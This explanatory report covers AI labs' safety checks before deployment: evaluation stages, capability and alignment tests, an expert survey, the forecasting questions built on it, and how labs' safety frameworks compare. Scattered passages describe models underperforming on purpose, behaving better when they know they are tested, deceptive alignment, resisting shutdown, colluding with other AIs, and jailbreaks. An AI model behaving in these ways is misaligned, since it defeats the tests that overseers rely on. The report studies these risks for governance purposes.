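# Safety checks at AI labs before deployment: what they are, how widely they are adopted, and whether they work

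## What a safety check before deployment is

A safety check before deployment is a test or review that an AI lab carries out on a model before training it further, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. The labs covered here build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their staff look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. They also look for weaknesses in safeguards (the refusals, filters and access limits meant to keep a model from causing harm) and for misaligned behaviour, where a model deceives people, seeks power or breaks rules when nobody asked it to.

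Labs have to test because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. A model picks up its skills and habits during training, which developers steer imperfectly. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that frontier models often show abilities their developers did not foresee. They were concerned about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which very few tests at the time addressed. Safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars also rely on tests of new products. In AI, the company that builds the product has mostly designed the tests, run them and decided what to do about the results.

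### Origins

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions and watched what people did with them, an approach it called staged release. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than fifty outside experts to look for dangers through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. In July 2023 many leading companies committed to evaluations and red teaming. A UK government paper that autumn recorded these commitments and urged labs to set danger levels in advance and be ready to pause if the matching protections were missing. Earlier that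 year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of a safety framework, a lab's public policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. Anthropic published the first one, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates to September 2023. In December OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI also promised in the framework to run tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) during training, a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

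### The stages of a model's life

Before a model is trained, there is nothing to test, but developers can study earlier and smaller models to try to forecast what the new one will be able to do. They also have to decide which training runs to examine closely. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a description of current practice from an industry body of leading labs, some companies skip the full tests for models trained with less than a set amount of computation. They make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. If a team expects a large jump in ability, it may identify the likely dangers before training begins and change the training data accordingly.

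The next stage is training. The model first learns to predict text. The lab then trains it to follow instructions and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Full tests are hard to run at this stage, so labs watch the scores from quick automated tests for sudden jumps. A jump in a risky area calls for closer testing. An unexpectedly low score can too, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues argued that if the results are bad, the lab can look for the cause, change its training methods, settle for a smaller model, or pause the run. Labs have started to put more weight on this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

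Internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, often begins before the public hears of the model. This hardly matters for some dangers, because a lone criminal with few resources can't misuse a model he can't reach. But a model that acts on its own might do damage from inside the company, a model skilled at deception might undermine the tests, and a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Frontier Model Forum noted that a check just before public release comes too late for these dangers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also separates internal from outside use in its headings. The company keeps models in sealed-off computing environments during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour before and during internal use, and adds protection against misuse when outside users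 get access.

Many models then go through a limited preview, where the lab restricts access to red teamers or trusted partners, or caps how much each user can do. Some labs open a preview before finishing their own tests if early signs suggest little risk. Labs aim to widen access as evidence of safety builds up. This approach suits dangers that grow gradually, but offers little protection against severe harm that comes without warning.

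Public release is the last point for a check before deployment. The check matters more when a lab publishes the model's weights, which it cannot take back, than when it offers the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw the model or tighten its filters the next day. Even with a model on the lab's own servers, testing continues after release, because users find applications that nobody anticipated and the lab keeps updating the model and connecting it to new tools.

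### Four kinds of check

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. Testers usually work on a version of the model without its safety guardrails, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends using every available means, including extra training and added software tools, with a specific attacker in mind. In an uplift study, which is a capability test with human participants, one group works on the steps of a laboratory protocol with the model's help, while a control group has only web search. The difference between the two groups' results indicates how much danger the model adds.

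An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, including whether it keeps to its assigned task when no one is supervising it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to look for behaviours such as pursuing long-term goals that neither developer nor user had supplied, resisting shutdown, and colluding with other AI systems against human interests.

A safety check can also test a model's safeguards. Testers try to talk the model past its refusals or slip a dangerous request past a filter. Some look for a jailbreak, a general trick that defeats every protection at once. Others test whether the protections hold in one field, for instance whether a user can still get help making a new pathogen. Safeguard tests go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum advises labs to repeat them when the training data or the protections change, when the model gets a new tool, and when it becomes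 part of a larger system.

A risk assessment combines these results, considers what the model would have access to, and ends in a decision. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a lab treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. The lab would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before deploying it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level of the company's framework, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards.

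The most demanding form of risk assessment is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Engine makers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that such a test is one step in a longer argument about how the makers designed and built the machine. On that view, good behaviour in final tests is weak support for a claim of safety if the lab can't also defend the choices it made during training.

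### Why ability and tendency need different tests

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". A success therefore shows that the model has the ability. A failure could mean that the model could not do the task or that it did not properly try, perhaps because the testers wrote poor instructions or left out a tool that a real attacker would have. Grey and Segerie (2025) conclude in *Safety by Measurement* that tests can confirm an ability but can never conclusively prove its absence.

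Testing for a tendency is difficult for a different reason, because testers want to know what the model does under ordinary conditions and how often. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses. A lab that runs 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If people then use the model a million times, it will happen about 100 times. The model may also behave better in the test than outside it if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

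Ability and tendency also call for different mathematical models. In the standard statistical model of ability, the chance of success on a task rises with the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that a tendency needs a different model, because a system can have too much or too little of it. In that model, each task has a lower and an upper bound, and the chance of success is highest when the system's tendency lies between them. One test question offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

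The researchers measured four tendencies, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on subjects beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar abilities performed differently on tasks, in ways that their tendencies predicted, so ability scores alone would have missed important differences. However, these are mild traits, and a system has little reason to hide its risk aversion. Deception is harder to measure in a system that is good at deceiving, and this work does not solve that problem.

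A lab that finds a model too weak to cause serious harm can worry less about how the model tends to behave. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the lab has to show that it is safe because of its alignment and safeguards, and evidence for those is harder to get.

### Three claims about a check

A lab that says it tests its models for danger may mean that it has a rule requiring the test, that it ran the test, or that the test reduced harm. A lab can have the rule without running the test, and can run the test without reducing harm, so each claim needs separate evidence.

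The evidence for a rule is the written policy, which researchers can count and grade. METR found that nine of the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025 set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for the frequency of its tests because its policy set no interval, either in time or in added computing power, and said only that the company typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training. The grade is fair to the text, but it doesn't measure how often the company tests, because a company may test constantly under a vague policy or miss the deadlines in a precise one.

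Outsiders depend mostly on a lab's own reports to find out whether it ran a check. The most important of these is the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. A detailed report is good evidence that a test took place, but weaker evidence that the test was hard enough. The lack of a report is weak evidence that a lab ran no test, since companies also run tests that they never publish. Counts of how many labs perform a check have the same limitations. Outside reviewers can confirm some of what a lab reports, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while much of the risk depends on how a company uses its models internally. Outsiders learn about some gaps in a lab's safety measures only when the lab discloses them.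 In August 2026, for example, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other internal workloads in which models could use tools.

Whether a check reduced harm is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it depends on what would have happened without the check. Experiments can provide a comparison, for example by measuring how often attackers succeed with and without a safeguard. But experiments use substitutes for the real danger, since nobody may lawfully build a weapon as a test, and a well-equipped study removes obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting into a laboratory. A serious real-world incident can show that a check failed or did not cover the danger. A year without incidents is harder to interpret, because the checks may have worked, the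 models may have been too weak to do much damage, or the lab may have been lucky.

Delays and pauses are another kind of evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and after early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company acted on what it had found, even though this set its research back considerably. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm, because nobody can observe how the training would have gone without it.

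## What experts recommended and what forecasters asked

In the spring of 2023, a few months before the first safety framework appeared, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what precautions AI companies should take (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 answered. About half of the respondents worked at what the researchers call AGI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.

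Each respondent rated up to 50 statements about what these labs should do. The researchers had collected the statements from the labs' existing and planned practices, published proposals and conversations with colleagues. Answers ranged from "strongly disagree" (−2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (+2), and respondents could also choose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory, and only 36 to 39 people responded to each of the 20 optional ones. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

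### What the experts agreed on

Fifty of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them, 47 of them strongly. Fifty also supported each of three other practices: dangerous capability evaluations, outside audits of models and red teaming by outsiders. The average scores for these four practices were between 1.76 and 1.90. Across all the proposed practices, average support was 85%. Only 16% disagreed with the most disputed one, a rule against releasing models far more capable than any existing ones.

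Support was weaker for some less familiar checks. Of those who responded to the statement on internal deployment, 78% wanted labs to treat it much like a public release, with a risk assessment first. Only 59% wanted labs to let researchers from other labs scrutinise a powerful model before deployment, while 18% said they didn't know and 15% disagreed. Each person accounts for two or three percentage points, so small gaps between these figures mean little. For example, risk assessment before training, at 94%, had two fewer supporters than risk assessment before deployment.

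Company staff gave new duties higher scores overall (1.54 on average) than academics (1.16) or people from think tanks and nonprofits (1.36). But they gave a lower score than everyone else (1.4 against 1.9) to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. With so few respondents, the difference on pausing was not statistically significant.

The survey is good evidence that a particular group of specialists agreed on a broad set of precautions. The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability, and acknowledged a likely bias towards people they knew. They suggested that later surveys include people from safety engineering and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some respondents had helped to develop the practices they were rating. For example, the public list of participants includes Toby Shevlane, whose paper on testing for extreme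 risks came out the same month. Such people know the subject well, but they are also likely to consider their own work useful.

The survey can't show that any of the practices works. Respondents didn't estimate how much a practice would reduce risk or what it would cost, and they gave no reasons for their answers. They could also endorse all 50 practices without choosing between them. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. A respondent who strongly agreed with red teaming might have meant a week's work by a few contractors or months of attacks by a large team. The statements also didn't specify when labs should act, so some respondents may have meant immediately and others as AGI came closer.

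The researchers held a workshop with 21 of the invited experts, who listed several reasons labs might not do what experts agreed they should. A lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, or might rush for fear that a less responsible company would get ahead. Some forms of cooperation could break antitrust law, and a lab's written account of a risk could be used against it in a lawsuit. The researchers also couldn't always tell what labs were already doing. They found public evidence of extensive risk assessments before deployment, but no public information about risk assessments before training.

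### From recommendations to forecasting questions

Sempere, *AI safety forecasting questions*, appeared in December 2023, seven months after the survey. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned this long list of questions because it wanted more accurate models of future AI progress. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin wrote the first part, and Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, completed the list.

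Seventy-seven of the questions are headed "AI Governance survey" and draw heavily on the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Forecasters typically predict what proportion of leading labs will have adopted a practice in 2025, 2030 and 2035. The 2025 date has now passed. Many of these questions are paired with one about whether governments will make the practice compulsory, usually with each date a year later.

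Every question has one to three stars for importance. Many three-star questions also have a label describing what to do with them. Some are suitable for a forecasting tournament, in which many people submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Others are worded as forecasting questions but may be impossible or too difficult to resolve, that is, to determine the outcome at the set date. Sempere admits that the boundary between these two groups is fairly arbitrary.

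| Practice | Experts who agreed | What a leading lab must do to count | Stars and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | Have a policy of always doing one, at least for models above some level of capability | 2 |
| Tests for power-seeking | 98% for dangerous capability evaluations in general | Test specifically for it before deployment | 3, tournament |
| Tests for manipulation | 98% for dangerous capability evaluations in general | Test for both the ability and the willingness before deployment | 3, tournament |
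| Review before training | 94% | Have a policy of reviewing dangers before a run, at least for systems above some size | 3, tournament |
| Checks during training | Not rated | Have some procedure for checking safety during a run | 1 |
| Assessment before internal deployment | 78% | Have a policy of assessing models even if only its own staff will use them | 3, tournament |
| Emergency procedure | 96% | Have an official procedure in case a model suddenly turns out to be dangerous | 3, tournament |
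| Published risk assessments | 86% | Have published one of its own assessments of a model | 3, tournament |
| Access for researchers from other labs | 59% | Let them test its models for safety | 3, perhaps unresolvable |

The questions' star ratings don't match how strongly experts supported each practice. Risk assessment before deployment was the most popular practice in the survey, but the question about it has only two stars, while the question about giving other labs' researchers access, an unpopular idea, has three. This may be because forecasters learn little from a question whose answer seems obvious. The list includes notes on the importance of some questions, but not these two.

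Unlike the others, the question about checks during training came from a suggestion by one respondent at the end of the survey, where people could propose practices that the researchers had left out. The suggestion was that labs run evaluations during training and be ready to stop and examine any run that looks risky. Nobody else rated it. A proposal for internal controls to prevent a single person or group from deploying an advanced system after the company's own reviewers have found it potentially harmful or illegal also came from one respondent and went unrated by others. That proposal became a three-star question, but it was labeled as possibly unresolvable.

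Several forecasting questions set a lower bar than the recommendations they are based on. Schuett and colleagues proposed that labs take "extensive measures" to identify and evaluate risks before deployment, but any risk assessment would count for the forecasting question. A lab would also get a yes for having an official emergency procedure it had never rehearsed, although they proposed that labs practise carrying out their emergency plans. Their statement on published assessments also called for labs to justify accepting the remaining risks. One published assessment is enough for the corresponding question, even if it covers an old model and lacks that justification. The question on checks during training omits the readiness to stop, and the one on access for other labs' researchers omits the condition that access come before deployment.

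The survey's main statement on dangerous capability evaluations listed misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples. The governance series has one question on power-seeking and another on manipulation, but none of the 77 questions covers tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers. A lab could run excellent tests of these abilities and get no credit. The manipulation question also combines an ability with a tendency. If a lab measures how well its model can change people's minds when told to, but not whether the model manipulates users unprompted, one judge might give it credit while another might require both tests.

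Forecasters also have to predict whether a lab that assesses risks before training will do so before making significant changes to an existing model's weights, for instance through fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples). In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted labs to treat significant updates much like new models, but 14% disagreed, one of the highest levels of opposition to any proposal. Labs adjust their models all the time, which makes it hard for judges to decide which changes are "significant".

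### Which labs count as leading

The list counts a lab as leading if, in the last two years, it carried out a training run that used at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest run up to that time. If the largest run as of June 2028 used 10^27 arithmetic operations, the cut-off would be 10^25, and a lab that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations that month would qualify. It would remain a leading lab until June 2030 even if the record had risen to 10^28 by then, because each run is compared with the record at the time of the run.

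In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) explains why the list has this kind of rule. A fixed list of names might leave out important Chinese labs, or become outdated when a new company overtakes the old ones. A rule based on computation avoids both problems and, Sempere says, errs on the side of including too many labs. But it depends on good records of how much computation each lab has used, and those may not exist in the future. If a company keeps the figure secret, outsiders have to estimate it, and whether a lab near the cut-off is included could depend on whose estimate the judges trust.

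Most of the questions are about proportions, so a small change in which labs count as leading can alter the answer a lot. If five leading labs have a policy, the answer is 83% when judges recognise six leading labs and 25% when they recognise twenty. In a note to the question on internal controls, Sempere suggests that a group should maintain a list of leading labs over time, which would at least give judges the same names to work from.

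The definition also gives every leading lab equal weight, regardless of how many people use its models. This is reasonable for measuring how widely the industry has adopted a practice, but less useful for estimating how much of the public's AI use involves models that have gone through the check.

### The resolution council

Many of the questions have no obvious source for an answer, such as an official statistic or a public register. For these, the list relies on a proposed "resolution council", a group of people who would study the evidence and give their best judgement. They could interpret unclear terms or estimate unpublished numbers. Many questions would be easier to resolve, according to the list, if someone found a council willing to do the work.

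The council would assign a probability to each possible number of leading labs that give access to researchers from other labs. If there were ten leading labs, it might put a 50% chance on two giving access, 30% on three and 20% on four. The average is 2.7 labs, or 27%. A forecaster who had predicted 30% would do well, though nobody would ever learn the true figure.

A council makes more questions answerable, but forecasters then have to predict what the council will conclude, which may differ from what the labs are doing. If council members tend to answer "no" when a lab has disclosed nothing, a forecaster who knows that a secretive lab runs a certain test would still do best to predict "no". Experts can weigh rumours and partial evidence better than most people, but being on a council gives them no right to read a company's private documents.

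### How the wording holds up

Vague terms cause trouble even when a forecast concerns something easier to inspect than a lab's safety policy, such as a restaurant's menu. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling food made from animal cells grown in a laboratory. When the bet came due five years later, an arbiter had to settle it because it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something.

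The question on risk assessment before deployment refers to "a policy of always" carrying one out, and people could disagree about what "policy" and "always" mean. A policy could be a published document, a private memo or a company-wide habit. "Always" seems to rule out exceptions, but many policies contain some. One judge might accept a written policy of "typically" evaluating models if the company has in fact evaluated every one. Another might reject it because "typically" leaves room to skip an assessment.

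The question also allows a lab to limit its policy to models above "a certain capability threshold". This is sensible, since fully assessing every minor model would waste effort. But the lab can choose the threshold, and if none of its models ever reach it, the policy never requires an assessment. The lab must also do some testing to find out whether a model is above the threshold, and judges might disagree about whether this testing is itself a risk assessment.

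Even the dates are unclear. "In 2025" could mean at any time during the year, throughout the year or on its last day. A lab that adopts a policy in March and drops it in October would count only under the first reading. "By 2025", which appears in other questions, could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't see much of the evidence. The question whether leading labs will monitor their large models for deceptive alignment (in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals) is labeled as possibly unresolvable, and Sempere notes that labs might not publish their safety precautions. Yet the question on assessments before internal deployment is supposedly fit for a tournament, although a company can use a model for months without telling the public that it exists. Emergency procedures and reviews before training are also hard for outsiders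 to verify, though to a lesser degree. Judges can resolve the question about published risk assessments with much more confidence, because they only have to check whether the assessments were published.

One pair of questions elsewhere in the list handles this difficulty well. Both ask how many labs will have let the Alignment Research Center, the group that tested GPT-4, examine a model before its commercial release. One asks for the true number, and the list marks it as perhaps unresolvable, while the other counts only labs publicly known to have done so and is marked as suitable for a tournament. The public version is easier to resolve, but its answer can only equal or understate the true number.

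Labs that get a yes may also differ widely in the quality of their checks. A lab that spends three months on a risk assessment, with outside experts and the power to stop a release, would count as having a policy, but so would a lab that asks an employee to fill in a form the day before the launch. Sempere gives whether labs' safety measures are "competent" as an example of a question that is hard to define precisely, which helps explain why so many questions are about whether a practice exists. But if journalists or regulators start to judge labs by whether they have a practice, a lab can improve its standing by adopting the least demanding version that qualifies.

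### A question that two judges would resolve alike

Rethink Priorities quotes advice from the forecasting platform Metaculus that resolution conditions should leave judges little room for discretion. The question about risk assessment before deployment could follow that advice if it were worded like this:

> On 31 December 2030, how many of the labs on the agreed list had a public document in force that required them to complete a written risk assessment before releasing any new model to outside users?

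Judges would also need rules for the cases most likely to divide them:

- A named organisation publishes the list of leading labs on 1 December 2030, and judges can't add or remove names.
- Only a document that the lab itself has published counts. Judges use a copy saved on 31 December, so a policy that the lab has withdrawn by then doesn't count.
- The document must state a duty, with a word such as "must" or "will". "Typically", "where appropriate" and "we aim to" are not enough, and neither is a duty that executives can waive.
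- The lab may exempt models below a threshold only if it has publicly confirmed that at least one model it released in 2030 was above it.
- The document must require each assessment to name at least one severe harm, report at least one test of the model itself and record a decision on whether to release it.
- Release means the first day on which anyone other than the lab's staff and contracted testers can use the model, including in a limited preview.
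- If judges find no public document, they record "no public policy found", and the lab doesn't count towards the total.

Under the original wording, two reasonable judges could disagree about whether a lab that promises to assess its models "where appropriate" qualifies, but here both would say no. Both would also record a lab with a strict but confidential policy as having no public policy.

With wording this precise, the answer would still be no if a lab published a thorough assessment with every model it released but had never promised to do so, even though its record would be better than that of a lab that made the promise and broke it. Sempere recognises that loose questions leave forecasters talking about slightly different things, while strict ones take a lot of work to write. He points to an approach from CSET, an American think tank, which combines several overlapping questions into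 an index because no single question captures the whole subject.

It would also be useful to ask what share of each lab's new models in 2030 had a risk assessment published on or before the day of release. A lab that had made no promise but had a good record would then get credit. Once the judges agreed on which documents count as assessments, they could settle most cases by comparing the assessment's publication date with the model's release date.

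## What the labs' written policies require

Many of the 2023 forecasting questions ask only whether a lab has a policy. When Sempere's list appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks and hardly any other lab had. More followed after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

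GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these documents served as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI explained in a separate document how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept its older framework as the basis of its safety work (OpenAI, 2026).

### How an if-then rule works

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises, each linking a threat, a threshold, a test, a protection and someone who signs off.

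The rule on biological weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. The threat is that terrorists would attack more often, using known pathogens or chemicals. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating such a weapon than the tools of 2021 did. Testers run automated questions about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent. If the results leave doubt, they can move on to a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red teaming by experts. A High model needs security controls against theft during development, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designated deputy then decides.

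Much of this depends on judgement. OpenAI chooses in advance a test score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group weighs that score alongside other evidence, including how sound the test was, and must then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets a pass mark for each safeguard but doesn't publish it. Its framework lists things it might measure, such as how much effort red teamers need to get past a filter, or how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, describes the 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the passages on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI has to be. The criticism seems right, since readers can check whether OpenAI described its safeguards but can't tell from the framework how good they had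 to be.

### Three policies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
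|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with a threshold | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement (two levels each) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| What triggers a test or review | A risk report every three to six months; an extra analysis for a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model | Any frontier model meant for outside use; much more capable agents, even if only staff use them; major changes to how people can use an existing model | Regular tests for signs that a model is nearing a threshold, with no fixed interval |
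| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An internal governance body that reviews a safety case |
| When the lab may go ahead anyway | When its leaders judge that the benefits justify the remaining risk | With weaker safeguards, if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones | Its adoption of the rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

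Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI's Astra reached the highest level of OpenAI's framework in this area. Anthropic treats the threats it lists as a minimum and can cover hacking in its risk reports, but the policy does not require specific protections based on how well a model can hack.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the likely harm didn't fit its definition of "severe", which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It now addresses persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Someone judging the 2023 question about manipulation tests would have to look beyond OpenAI's framework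 to give the company credit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped using growth in compute to trigger tests. In 2023, OpenAI promised to run tests at every doubling of effective compute. Its 2025 policy omits that promise and ties tests mainly to planned deployments. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, OpenAI will also test a version of it during development. Anthropic used to require a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, but now mostly follows a calendar schedule.

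At all three companies, the people who approve a model work for the company or sit on its boards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must give their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

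### Biological weapons under each policy

A model that could coach someone with an undergraduate science degree through making and spreading a known pathogen would probably cross a threshold at all three companies, and the required protections would be similar. Anthropic would keep its "ASL-3" protections: classifiers (AI systems that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls. It expects these to support a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI would apply the High safeguards described above. Google DeepMind would want a safety case before release, and recommends security at about the second of five levels defined by the think tank RAND.

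The policies set different thresholds for stronger models that could help create a new weapon. Anthropic's policy considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists, and if the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human help.

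OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security would be sufficient. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, identify the most likely routes to an attack and share them with policymakers. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including safeguards that well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably defeat and security at about RAND's fourth level, which should withstand routine operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic doesn't say that it expects to meet the recommendation itself for this threshold. Google DeepMind has a single threshold for biological weapons, so its policy doesn't distinguish between the two models.

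Under their written policies, OpenAI would have to stop working on the stronger model, while Anthropic could continue if its leaders judged the benefits worth the risk.

### How other developers' policies differ

Meta's framework of February 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its staff describe a catastrophe and ask whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause it. If so, Meta stops development unless it can reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that offers no more help than a competitor's free one wouldn't count. OpenAI says Meta influenced how it chose which risks to track, but OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the spread of capable models elsewhere doesn't change its threshold.

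xAI uses numbers. Under its August 2025 framework, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons and lie less than half the time on a published honesty test. Outsiders can check such rules far more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

Microsoft runs quick benchmark tests on its most capable models, repeats them at least every six months and assesses high-scoring models in more depth. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses any of its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research unless suitable safeguards are in place. In December 2024 a group of Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments, including red teaming, organised by an industry alliance. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published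 a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. None of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025 was Chinese.

### How the rules became less specific

Anthropic's first policy contained many precise requirements, and in October 2024 the company published a list of those it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model to show its full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. The policy also required a safety margin, so that a model would stay below a threshold even if its effective compute increased sixfold, but in one area the tests weren't designed to establish this. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed no more than minimal risk.

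Anthropic then loosened several of the rules. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because staff had been rushing to test often instead of improving the tests. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because it considered the science too immature for an exact figure. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at that level was a jailbreak available to large numbers of people, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger.

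Each of these reasons is plausible, but together the changes made it harder for anyone to catch the company in a breach. For example, a three-day delay can be identified only if there is a fixed deadline.

OpenAI's April 2025 update also removed its rule against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and experts disagreed about the update (Fortune, 2025). Under the old system, OpenAI repeated its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, a method it later called flawed. It now assesses each safeguard separately and can release a model rated High if it considers the safeguards sufficient. The new method shows more clearly how a safeguard might fail, but readers can no longer look up the release limit as a grade. OpenAI also replaced its emphasis on safety drills with continuous red teaming. Schuett and colleagues had proposed to their experts that labs rehearse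 an emergency plan.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

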